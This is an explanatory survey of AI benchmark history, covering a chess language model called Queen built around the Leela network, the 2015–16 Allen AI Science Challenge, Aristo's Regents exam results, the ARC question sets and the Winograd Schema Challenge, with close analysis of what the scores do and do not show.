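Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) reports that removing the engine lowers Queen's rating by 2,183 points, from 2697 to 514. Both ratings appear in the paper by Bhaskar and colleagues, but they come from different stages of training. The researchers removed the Leela network only from the early version, which was rated 1782 with it, and gave the language model a written list of the pieces instead. Nobody put a version without Leela through the seven rounds of training.

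The 514 is also not really a measurement, because that version lost all 32 of its games and the Elo formula gives no finite rating to a player who loses every game. Another early version that kept the Leela network but skipped the questions about the board also lost every game and got 514. So the Leela network was useless to the language model until training taught the model what Leela's numbers meant.

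With Leela, the early version avoided a mistake on the first move of 73.9% of tactical puzzles, compared with only 9.7% without it. The written list already contained the position of every piece, so the gap shows that the form of the information matters. But better tracking of the board may not be enough, because Leela's numbers also reflect which moves are possible and which attacks may follow, which gave the language model some of the engine's judgement as well.

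Queen doesn't just repeat Leela's choice. In 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, they chose the same move 46% of the time. But the language part loses some playing strength, since Novaknown gives the paper's rating for the Leela network alone as 2987.

Queen plays chess much better than GPT-5.6 Sol but explains it less well. Queen scored 2.76 out of 5 for using ideas such as forks and pins correctly in its explanations, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.61. GPT-5.6 Sol was also the judge, so the exact gap is doubtful. But Queen's explanations do describe patterns that aren't on the board, as Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge, and a human grandmaster would rarely make that mistake.

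### What the weak play means

Most of the evidence up to 2025 fits the idea that language models play chess badly because they can't keep track of a changing situation. For the newest models, choosing between legal moves seems to be at least as large a problem, since over 99% of their moves are legal and engines still beat them easily. Poor tracking may still cause some of their mistakes, because a model can make a legal move while overlooking a bishop on the far side of the board.

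Another possible explanation is that the models haven't been trained to play chess. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model on complete games and report a rating of 1788 against Stockfish at limited strength. That is below the professional level they claim, but far above most general models at the time. The small networks trained only on chess did better still. So this type of network can learn to play well, and there is no reason to think that language models can't improve.

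Lack of practice is a less convincing explanation than it sounds, however. The models' training text includes more writing about chess than anyone could read in a lifetime, while a child who has just learned the rules can soon beat an opponent that moves at random. By Chollet's definition of intelligence, needing so much specialised training is itself a shortcoming. Such training also doesn't always work. Bhaskar and colleagues tested C1-4B, a language model of about Queen's size that other researchers had trained to reason about chess, and it lost all 32 games.

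A practical objection is that this matters little, because a model with access to a computer can run Stockfish or write its own engine. Writing a simple chess program with alpha-beta search is a common student exercise. People use calculators without anyone doubting their intelligence, and the objection is decisive for someone who only wants a good chess move. Epoch AI says that chess has little broader significance, and values its chess puzzles mainly as a plausible test of planning and spatial reasoning.

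Keeping track of what has been done and predicting what each change will affect matter most in tasks that have no equivalent of a chess engine, such as managing a building project. Weak chess is only limited evidence that a model would have trouble with such work, because its training for the two differs.

A newly invented board game would be a fairer test than chess because it would have no recorded games or existing engines. If a model played it badly on its own but won after writing a search program for it, the model's weakness at unaided play would matter much less, at least for problems with clear rules.

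## The Allen AI Science Challenge of 2015–16

The Allen AI Science Challenge was a competition to build a program that could answer multiple-choice questions from American eighth-grade science exams, which students take at about thirteen. It ran from October 2015 to February 2016. The best program got 59.31% of the questions right, mostly by searching textbooks and study cards for matching words.

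### Why school exams

The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence (AI2), a Seattle research institute set up by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, organised the challenge. In *Moving Beyond the Turing Test with the Allen AI Science Challenge*, Schoenick, Clark and colleagues (2016) present exams as an alternative to two older measures of intelligence, the Turing test and winning at games. A machine passes the Turing test if its conversation is indistinguishable from a person's, but they thought chatbots had shown how easy it is to fool people. As for games, they call AlphaGo "a highly specific demonstration of a powerful algorithm" and point out that it couldn't hold a conversation or explain its own success.

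AI2 chose exams before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, so that win wasn't the reason. The Challenge ended a month before the match, and AI2's head, Oren Etzioni, was already recommending school tests in September 2015, according to MIT Technology Review's *AI Software Goes Up Against Fourth Graders on Science Tests* (2015).

The fullest case for using exams to test AI is Clark and Etzioni's *My Computer Is an Honor Student — But How Intelligent Is It?* (2016). Peter Clark led the work on Aristo, AI2's own exam-taking program. Exam scores can show gradual progress, and anyone who has been to school understands them. The questions also vary widely in how hard they are for a computer. A program can look up which part of a plant produces seeds, but it will have more trouble choosing gravel, sand, blacktop or grass as the best surface for fourth-graders' roller-skate race. Word associations are misleading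 because "sand" often occurs with "surface", "grass" with "race", and "gravel" with "graders", the machines that level roads.

Clark and Etzioni thought this variety would also protect exams against shortcuts, since no single trick would work on every question. But they said a computer that passed would "not necessarily" be intelligent, and they wanted exams to be one part of a larger battery of tests. The organisers likewise said that the Challenge tested only some of the abilities that go with machine intelligence, such as understanding language and using common sense.

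### The questions and the scores

AI2 licensed 5,083 questions, each with four options and no diagram. It gave the teams 2,500 to train their programs on and hid the other 2,583 among thousands of decoys in a final test of 21,298 questions, so the teams couldn't tell which ones counted. They had a week to run their programs on the test. A person answering by hand at a minute per question would have needed 355 hours, more than twice the 168 hours in a week. Teams also had to submit their code for checking. Of the 780 teams that took part, 170 submitted a final program.

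The last column of the table rescales each score so that guessing gets 0 and a perfect paper gets 1.

| Method | Score | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% | 0 |
| Plain search of Wikipedia | 40.7% | 0.21 |
| Third place, Alejandro Mosquera | 58.26% | 0.44 |
| Second place, Talkwalker | 58.34% | 0.44 |
| First place, Chaim Linhart | 59.31% | 0.46 |

The winner scored less than halfway between guessing and full marks. An ordinary search engine with no training achieved nearly half of the winner's improvement over guessing. Fewer than thirty questions separated the first three teams. Chance alone can move a score on a test of this length by about two percentage points either way, so the order of those teams doesn't mean much.

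### How the winning program chose an answer

Linhart's program estimated separately how likely each of the four options was to be correct. Most of its evidence came from information retrieval, which is what a search engine does. Linhart collected text from Wikipedia, free textbooks and websites where students share study cards. The program searched this text for passages that contained words from both the question and the option. It first cut words down to their stems, so that "conductor" would match "conducts". An option scored well if its words often appeared alongside the question's words.

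The remaining evidence came from the form of the questions and answers. *Decoding the prize winning solutions of Kaggle AI Science Challenge*, by the GitHub user vihari, goes through the code and lists many of these cues, including the length of each option, the number of words it shares with the question, and how often its words had appeared in correct answers during training. Linhart had noticed that the right answer was B or C more often than it should have been, so he also gave the program the letter of each option. Another cue was whether an option closely resembled one of the others, since examiners often write a wrong answer to look like the right one.

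Linhart used fifteen gradient-boosting models to combine these cues. Each model is a long series of small decision trees, and each tree applies a few yes-or-no tests to the cues and corrects some of the errors of the trees before it. With only 2,500 exam questions to train on, one big model would have left many useful cues unused, so Linhart gave each of the fifteen a different subset of the cues and took a weighted average of their outputs.

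He estimated that the program could reach about 55% with the search cues alone, or 0.40 on the rescaled measure. The cues from the form of the questions would then account for roughly an eighth of its lead over guessing. These form cues are shortcuts in the strict sense, and most would work just as well in an exam on a subject the program had no text about.

The other two prize-winners also got most of their marks from search. Talkwalker, a Luxembourg company that analyses social media, built a 180-gigabyte index, and Mosquera's program compared the options in pairs. Oyvind Tafjord, who checked the results for AI2, says in Vice's *Why AI Can Still Hardly Pass an Eighth Grade Science Test* that he would have expected search methods to score only in the mid-50s.

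### What search can and can't answer

One of the exam questions was how many chromosomes a human body cell contains: 23, 32, 46 or 64. Search works well on this question because plenty of textbooks have a sentence containing "human", "cell", "chromosomes" and "46". The only other serious candidate is 23, which turns up because the chromosomes come in 23 pairs.

Another question asked how city administrators can encourage energy conservation. The choices were lowering parking fees, building larger parking lots, making gasoline cheaper, and lowering bus and subway fares. A textbook is unlikely to contain the answer in one sentence. A person works out that cheaper fares will persuade some drivers to take the bus, that this saves fuel, and that the other three measures would all encourage driving. "Gasoline" probably occurs near "energy" more often than "fares" does, which would lead a search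 towards a wrong answer.

Schoenick and colleagues use these two questions to show how varied the exams are, but don't report how the winning programs did on them. Even a right answer to the second would not prove much, because its correct option is also the longest, and length was one of Linhart's cues.

On a question about what earthquakes tell scientists about the history of the planet, most of the leading programs chose the statement that dinosaurs became extinct about 65 million years ago, according to Vice. That statement is true and concerns the planet's history, but it has nothing to do with earthquakes. The correct answer was that the continents are continually moving.

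### An eighth-grade test without eighth-graders

AI2 compared the programs with guessing and with a Wikipedia search, but published no scores for eighth-graders or anyone else on the same questions. The omission is strange, since one of Clark and Etzioni's arguments for exams was that they make it easy to compare machines with people.

Journalists treated the winning program's score of 59% as a failing grade. AI2's *News Articles* lists two headlines from February 2016, in Wired and MIT Technology Review, that contain the word "flunks". But the Challenge had no pass mark, and without a human score there is no way to tell how hard its questions were for pupils. The average eighth-grader might have scored 90%, but could also have scored not much more than 60%, because examiners who want to tell strong pupils from weak ones avoid questions that nearly everyone gets right. "Eighth-grade" therefore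 describes the pupils the questions were written for, and the winning program may have done better than many of them or worse than nearly all.

Pupils taking a real exam also have to read diagrams. Clark and Etzioni found that 45 to 65% of the questions on New York's state science exams, the Regents exams, require a diagram. So even a system that did well on text-only questions would be untested on about half of such an exam.

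Even so, people continued to describe programs by school level. Bhattacharya (2017), in *A Survey of Question Answering for Math and Science Problem*, concluded that researchers were still some way from a system as smart as a middle-school pupil. When Aristo scored above 90% on a different set of eighth-grade questions in 2019, GeekWire wrote that the program had matched an eighth-grader's ability to pass a science test.

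### Davis's case against exams

Before the Challenge began, Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, had objected to using standardized science tests to measure AI. His paper *The Limitations of Standardized Science Tests as Benchmarks for Artificial Intelligence Research* appeared in 2014, though the current copy is dated 2018.

Davis's main complaint was that examiners leave out whatever they can take for granted in people, such as knowing that a watermelon won't fit in a sandwich bag or that you can't see with your eyes shut. Tasks that are difficult for people are often easy for computers, and vice versa (Moravec's paradox), so a program might handle the difficult material but not the obvious. Davis imagines a program that can manipulate the equations of general relativity but has no knowledge of how things work in the ordinary world.

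Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of pupils who understand the everyday world pass an exam, but only 5% of those who don't understand it pass. Pupils with this understanding are then 18 times as likely to pass, so a pass is strong evidence of it. Now suppose that 90% of programs with this understanding also pass, but half of those without it can pass by other means. The ratio drops to 1.8, and a pass is hardly evidence of understanding.

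Clark and Etzioni accept that examiners don't ask about obvious facts directly, but reply that pupils often need them to answer other questions. In one question, a student gives two identical plants the same soil and water, then puts one near a sunny window and the other in a dark room. To say what the experiment tests, the pupil needs some idea of a controlled experiment and has to know that a dark room has no light in it.

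Davis agreed that this was the kind of question he wanted, but he thought exams had too few of them. In a sample physics paper for the SAT, an American university admission test, he found that 8 of the 75 questions drew on everyday knowledge, mostly in minor ways. He viewed New York's fourth-grade exam more favorably because nearly every question involves the real world, but he considered its few physics questions entirely inadequate for testing a machine.

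The dispute is partly about what it means for a question to need a piece of knowledge. A person gets the plant question right by understanding the experiment, but a program might choose the right option without knowing what an experiment is, because "sunny" and "dark" are both associated with "light". Clark and Etzioni report that word correlations did poorly on this question. Better methods than those of 2016 might succeed, so this result doesn't show that the question can only be answered the way a person would answer it.

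Davis also found mistakes in the exams. A fourth-grade question from 2011 asks why a bicycle goes faster on a smooth road than on a rough one, and the official answer is that the smooth road has less friction. Clark and Etzioni had picked out this question as one that requires real reasoning, from smoothness to friction to speed. Davis says the physics is wrong. A bicycle wheel rolls without sliding, so once there is enough friction to stop it slipping, more friction makes hardly any difference. With very little friction, as on ice, riding is almost impossible. He attributes the slower ride to the bumps. A teacher could answer that "friction" here loosely means anything that resists the wheel. A pupil who knew all this would probably still choose "less friction" through skill at taking tests, because the other options were more friction, less gravity and more gravity.

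Another question gives the noon temperature in a city on four Wednesdays in March as 42, 45, 48 and 51 degrees, and the pupil has to predict the fifth. It is easy to write a program that answers 54 and much harder to write one that recognises the question as nonsense. Davis also noticed that the exam has very similar questions from year to year, so a program trained on old exams can score unrealistically high on a new one.

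Davis saw one serious advantage in exams, that the public understands them, but he thought it could easily backfire. A 2013 paper was titled "Verbal IQ of a Four-Year Old Achieved by an AI System", and Computerworld then ran a headline that called the system as smart as a four-year-old, though it couldn't chat or make up a story. Davis concluded that an AI program has no mental age, because its abilities and disabilities don't match those of any human who has ever lived. If he is right, testing some eighth-graders would have made the Challenge's scores easier to interpret, but "eighth-grade level" still wouldn't have been a good description of the winner.

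### Easy for people and hard for computers

Davis proposed a replacement called SQUABU (Science Questions Appraising Basic Understanding) in *How to Write Science Questions that are Easy for People and Hard for Computers* (2015). It has two versions, one with questions that any ten-year-old should find easy and one for people who have taken high-school physics.

| Kind of question | Example |
|---|---|
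| Time | A farmer who died over 200 years ago owned a dozen horses. Are any of them still alive? |
| Long sequences | Did Mary's canary have ancestors that were alive in 1750? |
| Impossible or pointless actions | Can you fold a watermelon? Can you put a tomato on top of one? |
| Cause and effect | You tear a page out of one of two identical books. What happens to the other? |
| Place | Ed's mother was in Los Angeles when he was born, and his father was in Boston. Where was Ed born? |
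| Combining facts | You spill bleach into your milk. Can you drink the milk if you take care not to swallow the bleach? |
| The body | Can you see your hand when you hold it behind your head? |
| Groups of objects | Some peanuts are lying next to a closed jar. You shake the jar. Where are the peanuts now? |

Many of these questions depend on facts that people don't bother to write down. A program that searches the web is unlikely to find a page explaining that you can't fold a watermelon. If every action in the test were impossible, a program could always answer "impossible", so Davis also included actions that are possible but too pointless for anyone to have mentioned.

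The high-school questions are often about laboratory experiments. In one, a chemist heats a compound in a test tube and collects the oxygen in an upturned beaker. The question is what would change if all the glassware were stainless steel. The chemistry would be the same, but nobody could see how much gas had collected.

Davis offered these questions as samples and did not report testing them on people or programs. He was confident that at most a few would be easy for the programs of 2015, and less confident that high-school students would do well on the harder set. Clark and Etzioni worried that anyone who writes such questions will test their own idea of common sense and overlook the rest. The questions also become less useful as a test over time, because they and the reasoning behind them are now on the web, where language models can be trained on them. Davis would have preferred tasks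 such as understanding an equipment manual or guiding a robot, although he admitted that these are harder to score.

### Predictions about what a high score would take

The organisers and their critic agreed that the methods of 2016 would not get near full marks. All three winners thought that reaching 80% would take deeper reasoning with scientific knowledge, and Schoenick and colleagues drew the same lesson from the contest. Davis had written that "statistics over surface features" could not solve such exams, which would almost certainly require major advances in how programs represent knowledge and reason with it.

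Davis's prediction seems slightly at odds with his own argument that a program could pass with very little everyday knowledge. The two are compatible if he had in mind a program that reasons properly about textbook science but lacks everyday knowledge, such as what a watermelon is.

Clark and Etzioni didn't entirely rule out a statistical solution. They wrote that some people might claim existing data-driven techniques would suffice with enough data and computing power and that, if so, "that in itself would be a startling result".

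The contest gave the sceptics some support. The top score rose from 32.5% to 58.8% by the end of January, but nobody passed 60%. However, the teams had only four months, and their failure is evidence only about the methods they tried. A program that scored above 80% would test both predictions, but deciding them would also require finding out whether the program was reasoning or just using much better statistics.

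## Aristo and the 90% score on the eighth-grade exam

In September 2019, AI2 announced that Aristo, its own exam-taking program, had scored more than 90% on eighth-grade questions from New York's Regents science exams. The top score in the Allen AI Science Challenge, which had ended three and a half years earlier, was 59%. Most of Aristo's score came from language models that hadn't existed a year before the announcement.

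*From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (Clark, Etzioni and colleagues, 2019) traces the project back to a 2003 pilot, in which people translated 70 pages of a chemistry textbook into a formal language. The computer could then answer the questions at the end of the chapter, but only after people had translated those too. A larger project gave experts better tools for entering knowledge but still couldn't cover enough of it. AI2 started again in 2013 with elementary science. This time the program had to read the questions exactly as written and collect most of its knowledge from text automatically.

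### Eight solvers

Aristo combined eight programs, or solvers, which scored the options of a question in different ways.

Three solvers used search and statistics. One searched 280 gigabytes of text, mostly from the web, for a sentence that shared words with both the question and an option. Another measured how much more often than chance their words occur close together. For two words *x* and *y*, this measure is

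log( p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y)) )

where p(x) and p(y) are the probabilities of finding each word in a stretch of ten words, and p(x, y) is the probability of finding both. Suppose "infection" turns up in one stretch out of 10,000 and "microorganisms" in one out of 50,000. If the words had nothing to do with each other, they would share one stretch in 500 million. If they actually share one in 5 million, the ratio is 100 and its natural logarithm is about 4.6. The last of the three linked questions to options through a list of 5,000 scientific terms.

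Three more solvers reasoned over facts or sentences taken from text. TupleInference searched 263,000 short facts, such as "Moon orbits planets", for the group that best connected the words of the question to an option. Multee estimated how strongly each sentence found by a search implied each option. For a question about which substance is a compound, it gave its highest score to a sentence that calls table salt a compound of sodium and chlorine. The third solver handled only questions about how an increase or decrease in one thing affects another. Clark and colleagues left this solver out of their results because there were so few questions of this kind.

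The last two, AristoBERT and AristoRoBERTa, used Google's language model BERT and Facebook's RoBERTa. Both models had learned by predicting missing words in large amounts of text. AI2 then fine-tuned them on 87,866 English comprehension questions from Chinese schools, followed by about 9,000 science questions, so nine tenths of the questions tested reading rather than science.

### From search to choice

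One question was what may cause infections: mutations, microorganisms, toxic substances or climate changes. The search solver found the sentence "Products contaminated with microorganisms may cause infection", which nearly states the answer.

AristoBERT also used the search results. For each of the four options, it combined up to ten of the retrieved sentences with the question and that option, then produced a score for how well the option fitted. The softmax formula then turned the four scores into shares that add up to 1, by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all four exponentials. The numbers below are invented to show the calculation.

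| Option | Number from the network | Exponential | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutations | 1.0 | 2.7 | 0.04 |
| Microorganisms | 4.0 | 54.6 | 0.82 |
| Toxic substances | 2.0 | 7.4 | 0.11 |
| Climate changes | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.02 |

Finally, Aristo combined its solvers' answers. It had learned from questions with known answers how often each solver was right at a given level of confidence, and how much weight to give each solver. It added up the weighted confidences for each option and chose the option with the highest total.

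A person can see why the search solver chose microorganisms by reading the sentence it found. Reading the retrieved sentences doesn't explain AristoBERT's answers in the same way. According to Clark and colleagues, it uses them in a more complex way that is harder to interpret.

### The results

AI2 ran the same program on five sets of questions it had not trained on. The ARC sets come from exams across the United States. In the table, Multee is the best of the reasoning solvers on most of them.

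| Test | Questions | Search solver | Multee | AristoRoBERTa | All of Aristo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regents, Grade 4 | 109 | 64.5% | 69.7% | 88.1% | 89.9% |
| Regents, Grade 8 | 119 | 66.6% | 68.9% | 88.2% | 91.6% |
| Regents, Grade 12 | 632 | 41.2% | 56.0% | 82.3% | 83.5% |
| ARC Easy | 2,376 | 74.5% | 64.7% | 82.9% | 87.0% |
| ARC Challenge | 1,172 | | 37.4% | 64.6% | 64.3% |

On the Grade 8 questions, AristoRoBERTa alone got 105 right and the full Aristo system got 109. Six years of work on search and reasoning had produced solvers that scored at most about 69% on them, and language models added nearly twenty points within months. The language models depended on some of the earlier work because they used sentences that the search solver had found.

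The 91.6% score is based on only 119 questions. The usual formula gives a standard error of √(0.916 × 0.084 / 119), or about 2.5 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 87% to 97%. The Wilson interval, which is more reliable for scores near 100%, runs from 85% to 95%. Aristo's true rate on such questions could therefore have been a little below 90%, though still far above the 59% of 2016.

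A bigger problem with comparing these two scores is that they come from different questions. The plain search solver got 66.6% on the Regents questions, more than the winner of the 2016 contest got on the contest's questions. The same solver would have scored only about 50% on the ARC questions as a whole, so the Regents answers were unusually easy to find by searching. The two ARC sets together make a fairer comparison, because about 43% of their questions come from the 2016 contest. Aristo's combined score on them was 79.5%. That is still a large advance in three years, and it is almost exactly the 80% that the contest's winners had thought would require deeper reasoning.

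### How much of the exam Aristo took

Aristo answered only the multiple-choice questions without diagrams, which made up about a quarter of the Grade 8 exam. It scored 91.6% on those questions. If every question counts equally and Aristo gets no credit for the rest, its score on the whole exam is 0.25 × 91.6, or about 23%.

New York regards 65% on the whole exam as meeting its standards and 85% as meeting them with distinction. Clark and colleagues note that Aristo would have earned a distinction if the same marks applied to the part it took. To reach 65% on the whole exam, it would have needed about 56% on the questions it skipped. Over thirteen years, the exam had 482 questions that required a written answer, and all but 38 involved a diagram.

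In *AI system finally passes 8th-grade science test*, Boyle mentioned these omissions and added that Aristo would have been useless outside the areas of science it had trained on. His headline was true of the questions Aristo took, but pupils are graded on the whole exam.

### What the checks found

AI2 checked in several ways whether the score was misleading. In one test, Aristo took the exams from 2017 to 2019, which had not been available when the project began, and got 93.3% on the Grade 8 questions. This makes it unlikely that the researchers had merely tuned the program to one set of questions. It is weaker evidence against contamination, because the state publishes its old exams online and the questions vary little from year to year.

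The researchers also trained a version of AristoRoBERTa on the answer options without the questions. It scored 37.8% on the Grade 8 set and 37.1% over all five sets. Guessing gives 25%, so the options alone closed about a sixth of the gap between guessing and a perfect score. Such shortcuts can't explain a score of 90%. They were more of a problem at Grade 12, where the options are longer and this version scored 47.9%, closing nearly a third of the gap.

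In another test, AI2 added four wrong options to each question, chosen to mislead AristoRoBERTa. Asked for the name of the condition of the air outdoors at a certain time of day, the program had correctly picked "weather" over "friction", "light" and "force". With the extra options, it picked "gradient". Its overall score fell by more than 40 percentage points. Options chosen this way were bound to lower its score somewhat, but few people would hesitate between "weather" and "gradient".

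When AI2 trained the solver on questions with eight options, its score still dropped, but only by about ten points, from 69.1% to 59.5%. (These scores are lower than Aristo's because the researchers used a single, simplified solver.) Much of the remaining drop comes from the lower chance baseline, which is 12.5% with eight options. On a scale where guessing gets 0 and full marks get 1, the solver's score fell from 0.59 to 0.54, and on the Grade 8 set it didn't fall at all. So the solver could learn to resist these traps, much as KataGo learned to beat the first attacks on it. KataGo's defences then failed against new attacks, but AI2 didn't search for new traps against the retrained solver.

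Davis had predicted that surface statistics would not be enough, and whether Aristo refuted him depends on whether what BERT learns counts as surface statistics. BERT had no explicit rules, and AI2 had added little scientific knowledge by hand to the solvers that did best. But AristoRoBERTa scored 19 points higher on the Grade 8 questions than the solver that measured word associations, which suggests that it had learned more than which words occur close together. Clark and colleagues say that nobody has defined reasoning precisely enough to settle how much of it Aristo did. The best solver's choice of "gradient" at least shows that it could miss a question that people find simple.

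### The AI2 ARC questions

By the time Aristo passed the Regents questions, AI2 had published a harder set. In *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (2018), Clark, Cowhey and colleagues collected 7,787 multiple-choice science questions for pupils aged about 8 to 13. They worried that simple methods could answer so many exam questions that progress on the easy ones would hide a lack of progress on the rest.

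They therefore ran two of Aristo's solvers, one based on search and one on word associations, on the whole collection. The 2,590 questions that both got wrong became the Challenge set, and the other 5,197 became the Easy set. "Which property of air does a barometer measure?" went into the Easy set because many web pages contain "barometer" and "pressure" together. A question that asked which property of a mineral you can determine by looking at it went into the Challenge set. The answer is luster, but hardly anyone writes that down, and "mineral" occurs more often with "hardness" than with "luster".

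So a "Challenge" question is one that was hard for two particular programs. The two sets have almost the same mix of grade levels, as assigned by the exam boards, and 41% of the questions in each are meant for eighth-graders. The Challenge set also includes the question about the bicycle on the smooth road, whose official answer Davis had called bad physics.

This way of choosing questions also made the test harder for any program that relied on search. When AI2 gave the search solver a different collection of text, it got 20% on the Challenge set, less than guessing, probably because some of the same wrong options scored well with both collections. The best of the other programs tested in 2018 got 27.1%, which is within the margin of error of guessing. From a sample, AI2 estimated that its text mentioned relevant knowledge for about 95% of the Challenge questions, so missing knowledge wasn't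 the main obstacle. But that knowledge was often spread across several sentences that a program would have to combine.

| Date | Program | Score on ARC Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | Best of the first programs tested | 27.1% |
| September 2018 | Best so far | 42.3% |
| September 2019 | Aristo | 64.3% |
| Early 2021 | A version of UnifiedQA | 81.4% |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 70B | 93% |

The second figure comes from *Answering Science Exam Questions Using Query Rewriting with Background Knowledge* (2018). UnifiedQA is a language model trained on many sets of questions at once, and Llama is a family of models from Meta.

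Part of the later rise comes from a change in how researchers present the questions. *In Case You Missed It* (Borchmann, 2024) points out that many researchers used to show a model one option at a time and pick the one it gave the highest probability. This makes little sense for a question such as which of several animals has the greatest mass, because a puppy is the right answer if the only other option is a chicken but not if there is also a horse. When Borchmann had GPT-4o sort the questions, it classified 31% of the Challenge set as hard to answer without seeing the other options.

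Llama 3.1 70B scored 64% on the Challenge set when given the answer options separately and 93% when given them together. Meta's published scores had jumped from 57.4% for Llama 2 to 92.9% for Llama 3, apparently because Meta changed the method in between. When Borchmann tested both models the same way, the gain was 7 points with the options separate and 12 with them together. Aristo's language solvers also scored each option separately, so the format may have lowered Aristo's 64% score too.

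With the better format, several models of 2024 scored between 90% and 93%, which makes them hard to tell apart. On OpenBookQA, a related set of elementary science questions, the human baseline is 92%, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B scored 96%.

### Written answers

Multiple choice makes some questions easier, because a program only has to recognise the answer, not produce it. AI2 tested how much this mattered by removing the options. Bhakthavatsalam, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Think you have Solved Direct-Answer Question Answering?*, went through all 7,787 ARC questions and kept 2,985 that still made sense without the options. They dropped "What best describes skin?", for example, because it was too vague.

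Paid raters gave the best program's answers an average of 81%. One of the researchers graded a separate group of 338 questions more carefully and gave the answers 85.9%, compared with 92.6% for the multiple-choice versions, so removing the options made surprisingly little difference. But the accepted answers average about two words, such as "phase transition" for what happens when water freezes, which makes the task easier than explaining a result in a full sentence, as a pupil may have to do.

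In *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science*, Schroeder, Ambarwati and colleagues (2026) tested nine models that anyone can download and run. The models wrote their own answers to 1,078 middle-school questions testing recall, concepts and applied reasoning. The best three scored 97% or 98% on the first attempt, while Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 80%. Llama did worse on applied questions (78%) than on recall (85%). OpenAI's OSS 120B, which came first, did about equally well on all three kinds.

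These scores are probably somewhat too high. A language model wrote the questions, three others checked them, and the researchers threw out every question on which the three disagreed. OSS 120B was one of those three, so the test contains no question whose official answer it had rejected. Another of the three then graded all the answers. Most of the questions were also so easy that nearly every model got them right, and the researchers ask whether the test is too easy. A former science teacher who reviewed a sample found that some questions didn't match the teaching standards they were meant to cover. Still, the smaller models' lower scores show that the grader didn't accept everything. A model that writes correct answers to nearly a thousand school science questions can do much more than Aristo could.

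### Diagrams

Progress on diagrams was slower. *From Terminology to Diagrams* (2026) compares models on questions from school science textbooks, some with a diagram and some without. Programs from 2015 to 2019 scored between 32% and 35% on the diagram questions, where guessing gives 25%. In the 2026 comparison, GPT-4o had the best overall score, mostly because of the questions without diagrams. A small model specially trained on scientific diagrams beat it on the diagram questions.

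GPT-4o dates from 2024, and later models are better at images. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a higher score than GPT-4 on visual processing, but still less than half marks. The gap between models' performance on text and on diagrams has probably narrowed, but it existed for years after text-only scores passed 90%. Anyone who took those scores as scores on the whole exam would have badly overestimated what the models could do.

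### The exam New York uses now

New York has since replaced the exam. According to *Coming Challenges of a New P-6-8 Science*, eighth-graders took the old one for the last time in spring 2023. In *State-level Scoring of Computer-based Elementary- and Intermediate-level Science Tests*, Warner announced the new exam for spring 2024. Pupils take it on a computer, and it follows newer teaching standards.

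NY Science Standards Wiki's *Spring 2024 Grade 8 Science Test* lists 25 multiple-choice questions and 28 that require a written response. The questions come in ten groups, each based on shared information. Eighth-graders must also complete four investigations in class before the exam, though these don't count towards the score. A program like Aristo could attempt fewer than half of the questions, even if none of the multiple-choice ones involved a diagram. A current language model could attempt all the questions, but it couldn't do the classroom investigations without a body or a helper.

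The wiki also gives the share of pupils who got each question right, which the 2016 contest lacked. On the first eleven questions this ranges from 17% to 73%, with an average of about 43%. These are only a fifth of the questions, and the old exam may have been easier, but the figures make it doubtful that a typical eighth-grader gets 90% on an eighth-grade exam. In 2026, 47% of pupils in Grades 5 and 8 were proficient in science, according to the New York State Education Department's *State Education Department Releases Preliminary Data on English Language Arts* (2026). A program that only matched the average pupil would fall short of what the state expects of eighth-graders, and one that scored 90% would be well ahead of most of them, at least on the exam.

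## The Winograd Schema Challenge and its 2016 contest

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in only a word or two, but the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. In 2011, Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed a test made of such sentences, which he called the Winograd Schema Challenge. Ernest Davis wrote most of the questions, which seem to require little besides everyday knowledge. He later objected that science exams take such knowledge for granted.

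### Councilmen and demonstrators

The schemas get their name from Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis on getting computers to understand English contains this example: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen. Replace "feared" with "advocated", and "they" means the demonstrators. As with the trophy and the suitcase, the grammar doesn't settle it. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, suggest that readers rely on knowledge of motives. A council that fears violence has a reason to refuse a permit, and so does a council dealing with people who advocate it. (Stereotypes about councils and demonstrators probably help too.)

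Like the organisers of the science challenge, Levesque wanted an alternative to the Turing test. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern argue in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012) that the Turing test rewards deception, since a machine that is asked how tall it is has to make something up. A program can also evade questions in conversation. Judges in the Loebner competition, a contest based on Turing's idea, had only five minutes to get past the jokes and canned small talk. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old boy, convinced ten of thirty judges that it was human. A Winograd schema question has only two possible answers, so a program can't evade it with jokes, and marking it doesn't require an expert.

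Levesque and colleagues considered claiming that anything that correctly answers a series of these questions is very probably thinking, in the full sense in which people think. They preferred the weaker claim that it is doing something we would say shows thinking in people. This claim is easier to defend, but it leaves open what else the machine can do.

### What a schema has to be like

Kocijan and colleagues list six conditions:

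1. The two sentences are the same except for one or two words.
2. Each contains two noun phrases and a pronoun.
3. Readers naturally give the pronoun a different meaning in each sentence.
4. Knowing which nouns a word can apply to is not enough to find the answer.
5. Knowing which words often occur together is not enough either.
6. Both sentences sound natural and are so easy that, ideally, a reader doesn't notice the ambiguity.

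The fourth condition rules out "The women stopped taking the pills because they were [pregnant/carcinogenic]." Pills can't be pregnant and women can't be carcinogenic, so a program could answer without reading the rest of the sentence.

The fifth rules out a sentence in which a racecar zooms past a school bus because "it" is going so fast, or so slow. Either vehicle could be going fast, but "racecar" and "fast" often occur in the same texts. Levesque and colleagues fixed the sentence by replacing the racecar with a delivery truck. They wanted the schemas to be "Google-proof", meaning that counting words in a huge amount of text would give a program little help.

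These two conditions turned out to be hard to check. Kocijan and colleagues ask which collection of text should decide whether two words often occur together, and point out that Google's results vary between users and change over time. It is also hard to separate facts about what a word can apply to from common sense, since knowing that women can be pregnant and pills can't is itself knowledge about the world.

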